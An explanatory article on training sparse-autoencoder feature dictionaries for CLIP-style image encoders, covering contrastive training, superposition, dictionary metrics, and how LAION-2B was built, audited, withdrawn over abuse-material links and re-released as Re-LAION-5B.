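# Feature dictionaries for CLIP-style image encoders trained on LAION-2B

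## What are a CLIP-style image encoder and a feature dictionary?

A CLIP-style image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. It is trained together with a text encoder, which turns text into vectors of the same length, so that matching pictures and captions get similar vectors. OpenAI released the original model, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), in 2021. The open-source project OpenCLIP has since reproduced it, and many OpenCLIP encoders were trained on LAION-2B, a public set of 2.32 billion English image-caption pairs.

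The vectors work well for search and classification, but people can rarely interpret the individual numbers in them. A feature dictionary is a large set of directions, often tens of thousands, used to rewrite each vector as a weighted sum of a small share of them. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as stripes, snow or a national flag.

### Training on pairs

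In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the original CLIP paper, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first trained a network to predict the exact words of each image's caption. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words a caption contained, in any order. Replacing word prediction with the easier task of matching the images in a batch to their captions improved efficiency a further fourfold, so they adopted matching.

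Take a batch of $N$ pairs. The image encoder produces a vector $u_i$ for each image and the text encoder a vector $v_i$ for each caption, all scaled to length 1. The dot product $u_i \cdot v_k$ is then the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $k$: 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. Up to the factor $1/N$, *VeCLIP* (2023) gives the loss over images as

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_k/\tau)}$$

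The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all $N$ captions. A second loss, $L_{\text{text}}$, does the same for the right image for each caption, out of all $N$ images. The training loss is the average of the two. It falls when matching images and captions move closer together and mismatched ones move apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

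The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities, and the model learns it along with its other parameters. It started at 0.07, and the training code kept it from falling below 0.01. At 0.07, a caption whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than another caption's gets about four times the probability. At 0.01, it gets about 22,000 times the probability.

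Training with this loss favours whatever helps to tell one caption from the others in the batch, so two pictures that differ only in something captions never mention can share a vector without increasing the loss. The loss also depends only on dot products, which stay the same when all the image and text vectors are rotated together. It therefore does not favour vectors in which any single number lines up with a concept.

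The trained model can also label images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The text encoder encodes a phrase for each candidate class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and the model picks the class whose text vector is closest to the image's vector.

### One image through the encoder

The image encoder is usually a vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Names such as ViT-L/14 give the model's size (L for "large") and the width of each image patch in pixels (14).

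In ViT-L/14, a picture of 224 × 224 pixels falls into 16 × 16 = 256 square patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels in three colours, or 588 numbers, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers, the patch token. The network adds a learned position vector to each one, since otherwise nothing would mark a patch as coming from the top left corner rather than the centre. It also adds one extra vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every picture and from which the network later computes its output. That makes 257 vectors, and they pass through 24 layers of two steps each:

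$$z' = z + \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. MSA, multi-head self-attention, is the only step that moves information between positions. For each token, each of its 16 heads computes weights over all the tokens and adds in a weighted mix of their contents. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. It expands 1,024 numbers to 4,096, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 1,024.

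Both steps add their output to the token's existing vector, and this running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the encoder normalises the class token and multiplies it by a learned matrix $P$ to produce the final embedding, which has 768 numbers in OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The encoder discards the patch tokens, so the information in them affects the output only if attention has already copied it into the class token.

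Because every layer adds, one can unroll the whole computation. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, did so for three OpenCLIP encoders trained on LAION-2B. Leaving normalisation aside, they wrote the final embedding $M(I)$ of an image $I$ as

$$M(I) = P\,[z^0]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l} P\,[\text{MSA}^l]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l} P\,[\text{MLP}^l]_{\text{cls}}$$

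where "cls" marks the class token and $l$ runs over the layers. Each term is one layer's direct contribution. The formula ignores indirect effects, where an early layer changes what a later one computes. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a recent method for interpreting CLIP from its weights alone, starts from the same sum.

Researchers train feature dictionaries mainly at two points on this path, and results from one do not carry over automatically to the other:

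- **The residual stream, after some chosen layer.** Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, sampled patch tokens there from a CLIP ViT-B/16. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, covered every layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32. Every picture supplies one vector per token, so a feature on a patch token has a location in the image.
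- **The final embedding.** Each picture supplies a single vector, and location is gone. In exchange, the vector lies in the space shared with text, so one can compare a feature's direction with the vector of a word.

The choice of token matters as well as the choice of layer, because a dictionary for the last layer's patch tokens describes vectors that the encoder discards.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

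A feature dictionary is useful because it is often hard to say what a single neuron responds to. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a classic vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. Joseph and colleagues found the same problem in CLIP ViT-B/32. They picked out the neurons most associated with blond hair, with land and water backgrounds, and with written words, but the images that activated these neurons most strongly had no clear theme in common.

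Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", because nothing in the architecture singles out its coordinate axes. One could rotate the stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and have the same network with different numbers in every slot. The rotation argument above shows the same for the final embedding. We should therefore expect individual coordinates to mix concepts in both places, even in an encoder that had only a handful of concepts to store. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons.

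The more interesting explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to show that if there are more properties than neurons, they cannot have one neuron each. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a very small network trained to compress five properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

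The pentagon arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of about 0.31, so when one property is fully present, its neighbours appear to be present at about a third of full strength. A nonlinear step can filter out this faint false signal, provided that few properties are active together. In $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be *nearly* perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$, so larger spaces can hold many more directions with little interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, reduces the hypothesis to two conditions, sparsity and tolerance for some interference. It concludes that rare properties are the natural candidates for superposition, while common ones may need their own directions with less interference.

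It is less clear how much of this applies to an image encoder with a thousand dimensions. The demonstration used small networks and synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what generalises to real networks. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition because they can have other causes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which adopts the superposition hypothesis, also cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemanticity arose incidentally from sparse regularisation or noise, without any shortage of dimensions.

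### From superposition to a dictionary

If the hypothesis holds, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and one might recover the list by searching for a set of directions that produces every activation this way. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) identifies this search as sparse dictionary learning, a problem Olshausen and Field studied in 1997.

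A small case in two dimensions shows what such a search prefers. Let the activation be $(1.2, 1.6)$ and let the dictionary hold the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Rebuilding the activation takes both of them, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. Now add a third feature, $(0.6, 0.8)$, also of length 1. It rebuilds the activation alone, at strength 2:

$$(1.2,\,1.6) = 1.2\,(1,0) + 1.6\,(0,1) = 2\,(0.6,\,0.8)$$

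Both codes are exact. The second is sparser.

The usual tool for finding the directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with a single hidden layer. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract features from a one-layer language model, and Stevens and colleagues carried the same design over to vision transformers. For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers, it computes the strengths of $n$ features, with $n$ much larger than $d$, and then rebuilds $x$ from them:

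$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Column $j$, written $w_j$ below, is the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. Joseph and colleagues expanded $d = 768$ dimensions to $n = 49{,}152$ features. With so many features, exact reconstruction is easy, so the method also needs a way to make the code sparse.

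**The L1 penalty.** The first method adds the sum of all activations to the loss, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)$$

In the example, the penalty is $2.8\lambda$ for the two-feature code and $2\lambda$ for the one-feature code, so training favours the third feature. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making them longer and the activations smaller. The penalty also makes every active feature too weak. With only the third feature active at strength $s$, the loss is $(2-s)^2 + \lambda s$, which is smallest at $s = 2 - \lambda/2$ rather than 2.

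**TopK** drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations, setting the rest to zero (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, so the three features score 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. TopK with $k=1$ keeps only the third and rebuilds the activation exactly. A plain ReLU with no biases would keep all three and produce $(2.4, 3.2)$, twice the target, so an L1 dictionary has to learn biases that set the first two to zero. On activations from the language model GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues got better reconstructions from TopK than from ReLU at equal sparsity, and the gap widened as the dictionaries grew.

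TopK keeps the same number of features, $k$, for every input, whether the image shows a blank wall or a crowded street. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this by keeping the largest activations across a batch, $k$ per input on average, so some inputs can use more features and others fewer.

### How to read the usual numbers

L0 is the average number of features active on one input, so it depends on what counts as an input. Joseph and colleagues trained an L1 dictionary on ImageNet images for the output of an MLP in CLIP ViT-B/32 (layer 2 in their numbering), before that output joins the residual stream. The dictionary's L0 is 294 per token, 14,676 per picture (50 tokens in this encoder), and 12 on the class token alone.

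Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces. With $\bar{x}$ for the average activation and the sums running over many inputs,

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for answering with the average every time. The dictionary just described reaches 0.817. When Joseph and colleagues cut the L1 penalty to a tenth, explained variance at the same spot rose to 0.981, but L0 rose to 1,939. The activation has only 768 numbers, and any 768 independent directions can rebuild every possible activation perfectly if the weights are chosen freely, so a code that uses 1,939 directions has simplified nothing. Explained variance therefore means little without L0. For comparison, Joseph and colleagues' TopK dictionaries for the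 residual stream of the same encoder hold L0 at 64 and explain between 0.68 and 0.83 of the variance, depending on the layer.

Reconstruction error and the number of active features can mislead even when considered together, because a bigger dictionary improves both. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary with infinitely many features could assign one to every possible activation and reconstruct everything with a single active feature, but we would learn nothing from it. A small reconstruction error can also remove information the network needs. They replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature dictionary. On a common measure that scores deleting the activations as zero, the dictionary preserved 98.2% of performance, yet the modified model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 is a language model, but the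 arithmetic is not specific to text.

A dead feature is one that never activates on the data examined. Dead features waste capacity, and without countermeasures Gao and colleagues found that they can make up as much as 90% of a large dictionary. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. The count depends on how long a feature must be inactive to be considered dead. Gao and colleagues used ten million tokens, while *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) counts training steps. In a ViT-B/32, ten million tokens amount to only 200,000 images, and a feature for something rare could easily not activate on any of them.

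Steering means changing a feature's activation and observing what changes in the output. In the procedure of Stevens and colleagues, one encodes the activation, notes the reconstruction error, alters the chosen feature, decodes, and adds the error back before letting the network continue. The algebra collapses to something simple. If feature $j$ goes from strength $a$ to $a'$, the new activation is

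$$x' = x + (a' - a)\,w_j$$

Because the rest of the dictionary cancels out, steering tests only one direction and can work well even in a dictionary that reconstructs badly. Steering in the residual stream is an experiment on the network, since the change has to pass through the remaining layers. No layers remain after the final embedding, so steering there simply shifts the dot product with a text vector $v$ by $(a'-a)\,w_j\cdot v$, which we can calculate directly.

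None of these quantities measures whether a feature is a concept, a property that a person can name or recognise. In the two-dimensional example, suppose $(1,0)$ stands for red and $(0,1)$ for round. A dictionary trained on many pictures of red balls can use one fewer active feature for each picture by adding $(0.6, 0.8)$, whether or not anything in the encoder represents red balls as a distinct kind of thing. Elhage and colleagues would count "cat" and "car" as genuine features of the input and "cat + car" as a mixture, but they concede that they have no satisfactory definition to separate the two, and the SAE's loss contains no such distinction. Stevens and colleagues write that each nonzero element "likely corresponds to a distinct semantic concept", but this needs checking for each feature, and a few examples that activate the feature strongly are not enough. Gao and colleagues describe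 a language-model feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly on an automated test, though the feature does not fire on most uses of the word.

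## What is in LAION-2B, and how was it made?

LAION-2B is a list of web addresses of images, each with an English caption. LAION, a German non-profit organisation that relied on unpaid volunteers, released it in March 2022 as the English part of a larger list called LAION-5B. OpenAI had published CLIP but not the 400 million image-caption pairs used to train it, so outsiders could neither inspect the data nor repeat the training. LAION set out to build an open substitute, with sponsorship from Hugging Face and Stability AI.

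The dataset limits which visual concepts an encoder could learn. It is also the obvious place to look for the images a feature was learned from, although what happened to it after 2023 makes them harder to find.

### From web pages to pairs

The raw material comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. A snapshot from around 2022 covers some 3 billion pages. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they turned these pages into pairs between September 2021 and January 2022:

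1. They searched the pages' metadata for HTML image tags and kept those with alt-text. Site owners write alt-text for screen readers, for browsers that cannot show the image, and for search engines. In LAION-5B it serves as the caption.
2. A language detector, CLD3, sorted the captions into English, another language, or no language it could identify with confidence.
3. About 300 small cloud machines downloaded the images, each working through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes.
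4. They dropped pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, along with oversized and possibly malicious files.
5. They compared each remaining image with its caption using CLIP and dropped the pairs that matched poorly.

Filtering reduced more than 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion are English. The CLIP comparison removed around 90% of the candidates.

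According to LAION's announcement of the dataset, *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the team also removed duplicates by keeping a compact record of the image URLs already seen and skipping any that came up again. This method compared only URLs, so it treated the same image at a second URL as new.

### What it means to filter with CLIP

The CLIP model in step 5 was OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a small encoder. For each English pair, the team computed the cosine similarity of the image and caption vectors, and kept the pair if the similarity was at least 0.28, where the maximum is 1. Only about one candidate in ten passed. Beaumont reports that the team set the cut-off by looking at test results. OpenAI had not yet released its larger encoders when the work began, and the team stayed with ViT-B/32 for consistency. Schuhmann and colleagues suspect that the larger ViT-L/14 would have produced a cleaner dataset,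 but they left testing this to future work.

So one model, trained on 400 million private pairs, determined which pairs later models would learn from. If a web page shows a rare mushroom with only its Latin name as alt-text, and ViT-B/32 never learned that name, the similarity will probably be low and the filter will drop the pair even though the caption is accurate, whereas a photo of a mug captioned "mug" stays in. The filter therefore tends to remove pairs that could have taught a later model something new. It can also keep bad pairs, because when ViT-B/32 wrongly associates a word with some kind of picture, pairs with the same mistake score well. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset takes on CLIP's "flaws and model biases", and they expect the filter to keep some weakly related pairs and lose some good ones.

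This inheritance is limited because the old encoder only determines which pairs are kept, and the new encoder is not trained on its vectors. The new encoder learns from the remaining images and captions, which can contain more information than they needed to pass the filter. If the mushroom's caption had been its Latin name followed by "mushroom in a forest", the last four words might have raised the pair's similarity above 0.28, and the new encoder could then have learned the Latin name too. The new encoder can also outperform the old one. A ViT-B/32 that Schuhmann and colleagues trained on LAION-2B reached 65.7% in zero-shot classification on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's encoder of the same size.

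Researchers who find the same concept in an OpenAI encoder and in one trained on LAION-2B cannot count it as two independent discoveries, because LAION used OpenAI's CLIP model to help select the dataset. To separate the filter's effect from what any encoder would learn from the web, they need a third encoder trained on pairs selected some other way.

### Sets with similar names

"LAION-2B" on its own normally means the English subset, also written LAION-2B-en. LAION calls the multilingual subset, which is almost as large, laion2B-multi. Its most frequent language is Russian (10.6%), followed by French, German, Spanish and Chinese. Another version of laion2B-multi has its captions translated into English. These captions look like those of LAION-2B-en, but the images come from the multilingual subset, so it is a different training set.

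LAION-400M was released in August 2021 and is the older dataset. Schuhmann and colleagues treat it as a subset of LAION-5B. Its similarity cut-off was stricter, at 0.30 instead of 0.28. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) mention this difference when they compare the two datasets in *Into the LAION's Den*.

| Set | Pairs | Captions | CLIP cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.32 billion | English | 0.28 |
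| LAION-2B-multi | 2.26 billion | more than 100 other languages | 0.26, with a multilingual CLIP |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1.27 billion | no language detected | 0.26, with a multilingual CLIP |
| LAION-2B-multi, translated | drawn from LAION-2B-multi | translated into English | as for LAION-2B-multi |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | English | 0.30 |

The first three rows add up to LAION-5B. The division between them is approximate. Schuhmann and colleagues' random examples include "Peugeot 308 2013 sedan" in the multilingual subset and "Europe, Italy" in the subset with no identified language. Captions that consist only of a product or place name contain little evidence of their language, so the detector placed many such pairs outside LAION-2B even when an English speaker could easily read them.

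### What the pairs look like

The four random examples from the English subset in the same paper are a spiral notebook with beach umbrellas on it, a BMW with a caption that looks like a file name, a book on Bible study, and an angle grinder whose caption includes its part number. Four pairs are too few to prove much, but larger counts also show that much of LAION-2B comes from commerce. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *WHAT'S IN MY BIG DATA?*, counted the web domains behind the pairs and found that a single image server of the online shop platform Shopify supplies about 6% of the pairs. They list Pinterest, Shopify, SlidePlayer, Amazon and eBay as the most common sources of caption text.

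Captions are short, with a median of 54 characters and an average of 67 by Beaumont's statistics. One in twenty has 21 characters or fewer, and one in twenty has 152 or more. Elazar and colleagues found 81 captions made up entirely of white space and one that runs to 131,077 words and punctuation marks. Many captions don't describe the image. Schuhmann and colleagues mention text written to attract search engines and incoherent lists of keywords, but don't estimate how common either is. The CLIP filter catches only some of these captions, since a list of keywords can score well if a few of them fit the image.

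The images are also small, with a median width of 340 pixels and a median height of 320. About a quarter are no wider than 225 pixels, roughly the width of the 224 × 224 input that standard encoders take. Many images therefore reach the encoder at or above their original size and have no fine detail to lose in resizing. Only 76 million, about 3%, exceed 1,024 pixels in both width and height.

LAION ran two detectors over the images and published their scores with each image-text pair. The watermark detector flags 6.1% of LAION-2B. Beaumont acknowledges that the developers found it hard to distinguish watermarks from other small text in images, and settled on a model that catches the obvious marks of stock-photo sites. The other detector gives each image a probability of being "unsafe", which mostly means pornographic or sexualised. At a cut-off of 0.5, it flags 2.9% of LAION-2B, close to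 the 3% that Schuhmann and colleagues report for LAION-5B as a whole.

The 2.9% is the share of images the detector flagged, which may differ from the share that are sexual. Beaumont gives the detector's accuracy as 96.1%, measured on 3,000 images, half of them unsafe. If it also wrongly flagged 3.9% of safe web images, it would flag more than 2.9% of a dataset with no sexual images. Its error rate on ordinary web images must therefore be lower than on the test set, but these figures aren't enough to work out how many of the flagged images are sexual. Beaumont thinks the true shares of unsafe and watermarked images may both be lower than the flagged shares. The detector takes CLIP vectors as input, so this part of the dataset's documentation also depends on a CLIP model.

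Schuhmann and colleagues used a separate classifier, Q16, to detect violence, hate symbols and other disturbing content. It flags weapons and violent scenes, and sometimes Halloween costumes, comics and film stills.

### Repeated images and repeated captions

The pipeline compared only URLs, so a popular picture could enter the dataset many times. Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) used CLIP image vectors to look for these copies in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*. Comparing every pair among two billion vectors takes a lot of compute, so they compressed each vector to a few bytes and searched for nearest neighbours among the compressed vectors.

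Compression makes it harder to decide what counts as a copy. Write $q(y)$ for the compressed version of vector $y$, and $d(x,y) = \lVert x - q(y)\rVert$ for the distance from an original vector $x$ to it. Even the distance from a vector to its own compressed version, $d(x,x)$, is not zero, and it is larger in some regions of the space than in others. A fixed distance threshold therefore worked badly. Webster and colleagues instead called $y$ a duplicate of $x$ if

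$$\frac{|d(x,x) - d(x,y)|}{d(x,x)} < 0.01$$

If the two images are the same, they compress to the same code, so both distances are equal and the fraction is zero, no matter how much detail the compression lost.

Webster and colleagues found 625, 640 and 682 million duplicates with three versions of the method. The largest figure, which they round to 700 million, is 29% of LAION-2B. They checked 100,000 of these claimed duplicates by comparing their uncompressed CLIP vectors, which confirmed about 91%. This check only compares compressed CLIP with full CLIP. People inspected only whether the threshold on the full vectors was strict enough. Based on a separate test, Webster and colleagues expect that the method also misses some copies, so the true number of duplicates could be higher or lower than their estimate.

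Some images occur thousands of times in LAION-2B. Webster and colleagues show one with more than 5,000 copies, which the image generator Stable Diffusion reproduces almost exactly. Stable Diffusion also copies a picture of Sylvester Stallone whose German caption should have excluded it from the English subset.

Elazar and colleagues looked for duplicate captions, ignoring the images. They computed a hash of each caption, a short code that is the same for identical text. Of the 2.32 billion captions, 1.25 billion (54%) have at least one exact duplicate, and these form 342 million groups of identical captions. The most common caption, "Front Cover", occurs about a million times.

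Part of the gap between 29% and 54% comes from how duplicates are counted. The 54% includes every member of a group, even the one that a cleaned dataset would keep. If one caption from each group stays, 1.25 − 0.34 = 0.91 billion are surplus, or 39%. Webster and colleagues go through the dataset in order and assign later copies to the first one, so their 29% appears to include only the surplus. If so, it should be compared with the 39%.

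The rest of the gap is real, because captions and images repeat for different reasons. Very different books can all have the caption "Front Cover", and the same news photo can appear on many sites under different headlines. The tests also differ in strictness. Changing one letter makes a caption unique, while resizing an image barely changes its CLIP vector. Neither number measures how often the same image appears with the same caption.

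Repeated captions limit how well a contrastive model can match images to their captions. Schuhmann and colleagues used batches of 46,592 pairs to train a ViT-B/32 on LAION-2B. If about one pair in 2,300 has the caption "Front Cover", a random batch contains about 20 of them. For each of these images, the loss counts one of the 20 identical captions as correct and the other 19 as wrong. Because the captions are identical, the model can give the correct one a probability of at most 1/20, however well it recognizes book covers. Repeated images make features harder to interpret. People usually interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, and in a dataset with duplicates the top twenty may all be copies of the same photo.

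### Hateful captions

While LAION's detectors analyze images, Birhane and colleagues audited the captions. They sampled 100,000 captions from each file in the two English datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B. They ran these through pysentimiento, an open-source text classifier trained to detect misogyny and racism. The classifier estimates the probability that a caption is hateful, that it targets a particular group or person, and that it is aggressive. They counted a caption as a failure if any of the three probabilities exceeded 0.5.

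The failure rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M (95% confidence interval 0.292% to 0.304%) and 0.344% in LAION-2B (0.341% to 0.347%). The samples are so large that chance cannot explain the difference. At the LAION-2B rate, about 8 million captions in the full dataset would fail.

The number of these that are hateful is less certain. At rates this low, a classifier that wrongly flagged three in a thousand harmless captions would produce nearly the whole result. One of the paper's examples, which got a hate probability of 0.90, is a political headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Some readers would call that hateful and others merely partisan. Birhane and colleagues say they know of no research on how well pysentimiento works on different varieties of English or on particular topics, and they ask others to repeat the audit with other classifiers.

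The comparison between the two datasets is more reliable, since the same classifier was used on both. Birhane and colleagues conclude from it that "scale exacerbates hateful content". But LAION-2B also has a looser similarity cut-off than LAION-400M and may draw on worse parts of Common Crawl, and they suggest both as possible explanations. The effect of the cut-off would be simple to test. LAION published the similarity score of every pair, so one could recompute the failure rate for only those LAION-2B pairs that score 0.30 or more. If the difference between the datasets disappeared, the looser cut-off would explain it, rather than the size.

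The audit also shows that filtering by image leaves much of this text in place. Of the images that LAION's detector rates as unsafe, 6.25% have a caption with a hate probability above 0.5, compared with 0.24% of the rest. But the rest make up about 97% of the dataset, so they still account for more than half of the hateful captions. Birhane and colleagues also read through samples and found harmless pictures with captions about sexual violence against women.

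### Withdrawal and re-release

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION had used CLIP vectors to filter out illegal content before the release, but this material passed the filter. LAION's datasets hold only links, as it stressed in a statement at the time, but anyone who trains a model on them has to download the images.

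On 19 December 2023, LAION withdrew the dataset and all derived versions it knew of, and urged users to delete their copies or remove the suspect links. The Stanford report went further, recommending that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). That recommendation is about generators, whereas an encoder trained on the same links cannot produce pictures.

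LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it found the links by comparing hashes, without opening them. It had computed a hash of every image file in LAION-5B in early 2023, as a safeguard after Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied how attackers might plant false samples in such datasets. Two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and addresses, and Thiel supplied hashes from his own work. Comparing the lists produced 2,236 matches, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION removed them all, along with links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they could lead to private information about children.

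LAION presents 2,236 as an upper bound because many of the links no longer work. That figure limits only the number of links to files on those lists. The original dataset could have contained more abuse material, because this kind of hash changes completely when someone resizes or re-saves a picture, and no list covers images that the organisations have never seen.

The new release comes in two versions, and both cut far more than the matched links:

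- **Re-LAION-5B-research** leaves out pairs whose image has an unsafe score above 0.95 and whose caption also contains suspicious keywords. LAION chose 0.95 because almost all the matched images scored above 0.99 and none below 0.95. This removes 22.4 million pairs from the English subset and 65 million in total.
- **Re-LAION-5B-research-safe** leaves out most sexual content of any kind by removing every pair with an unsafe score above 0.45. This takes 60.9 million pairs from the English subset and 176 million in total.

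LAION reports that Re-LAION-5B has 5.53 billion pairs, about 320 million fewer than the original, so these two filters account for only part of the reduction.

### Matching features to the original images

Researchers can now apply for either version on Hugging Face by giving an affiliation and agreeing to use the data for research. They receive a list of links and captions. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2025) describes a new dataset built from the English part of the safe version. The encoders, however, were trained on the original LAION-2B, as it stood on the web when their developers downloaded it.

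The removed pairs make up less than 3% of the English subset, so their absence hardly matters for most visual concepts, but it matters a great deal for a few. For example, if someone searches the safe version for the images that most activate an encoder's nudity feature, nearly all the right ones will be missing. The feature may look dead, or the search may return beach photos and classical statues and suggest a label that is too mild. Anyone using Re-LAION-5B in this way should check whether the filters targeted the feature's subject.

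The number of dead links is a bigger unknown, and none of the works above measures it. Schuhmann and colleagues warned from the start that they could not guarantee that the images would stay online, and that the dataset was too large for them to archive. LAION estimates that about 1,228 of its 2,236 matched links were dead, but organisations work to take such material down, so this share cannot be applied to the other links. In 2022, Beaumont counted 76 million images with at least 1,024 pixels on each side, while Merchant and colleagues later had 39 million left after applying the same minimum size. However, they also dropped elongated pictures in that step, and the safe version had already lost some images, so the difference is not an estimate of dead links either. The losses are unlikely to be random. Shops take product pages down when products sell out, and much of LAION-2B comes from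 shops, so product pictures may be disappearing faster than others.

A working link can also lead to a different picture from the one used to train the encoder. Researchers can use the image hashes to discard downloads that do not match. But the hashes date from early 2023, so a picture that changed after it was collected but before the hashes were made would still pass the check.

Researchers studying dictionaries on the final embedding could once avoid downloading the images. LAION published ViT-L/14 embeddings for every image in LAION-5B, 9 terabytes in all, which let researchers search the whole dataset for the images that most strongly activate a feature. However, these embeddings come from OpenAI's encoder, not one trained on LAION-2B, and dictionaries on the residual stream require the images themselves. The laboratories best placed to match features to training images are those that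 still hold a complete download from before the withdrawal, and nobody without such a copy can fully reproduce their findings. LAION advises these laboratories to compare their copies with the new list and delete anything not on it.

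## Which encoders were trained on LAION-2B, and how do they compare with OpenAI's CLIP?

OpenCLIP is a training program and also the collection of models that people have trained with it. The name "OpenCLIP ViT-L/14" is therefore ambiguous, since the OpenCLIP collection includes models trained on LAION-400M, on LAION-2B and on DataComp-1B, another public set of image-text pairs. These are the main vision transformers trained on LAION-2B:

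| Encoder | End of release name | Layers | Residual stream width | Final embedding width | ImageNet, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | laion2B-s34B-b79K | 12 | 768 | 512 | 66.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | laion2B-s34B-b88K | 12 | 768 | 512 | 70.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | laion2B-s32B-b82K | 24 | 1,024 | 768 | 75.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | laion2B-s32B-b79K | 32 | 1,280 | 1,024 | 78.0% |
| ViT-g/14 | laion2B-s12B-b42K | 40 | 1,408 | 1,024 | 76.7% |
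| ViT-g/14, trained longer | laion2B-s34B-b88K | 40 | 1,408 | 1,024 | 78.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | laion2B-39B-b160k | 48 | 1,664 | 1,280 | 80.1% |

The widths and most of the accuracies come from *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). The LAION-5B paper reports a different ViT-B/32 from the one here, trained with smaller batches, that reached 65.7%.

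### Reading the names

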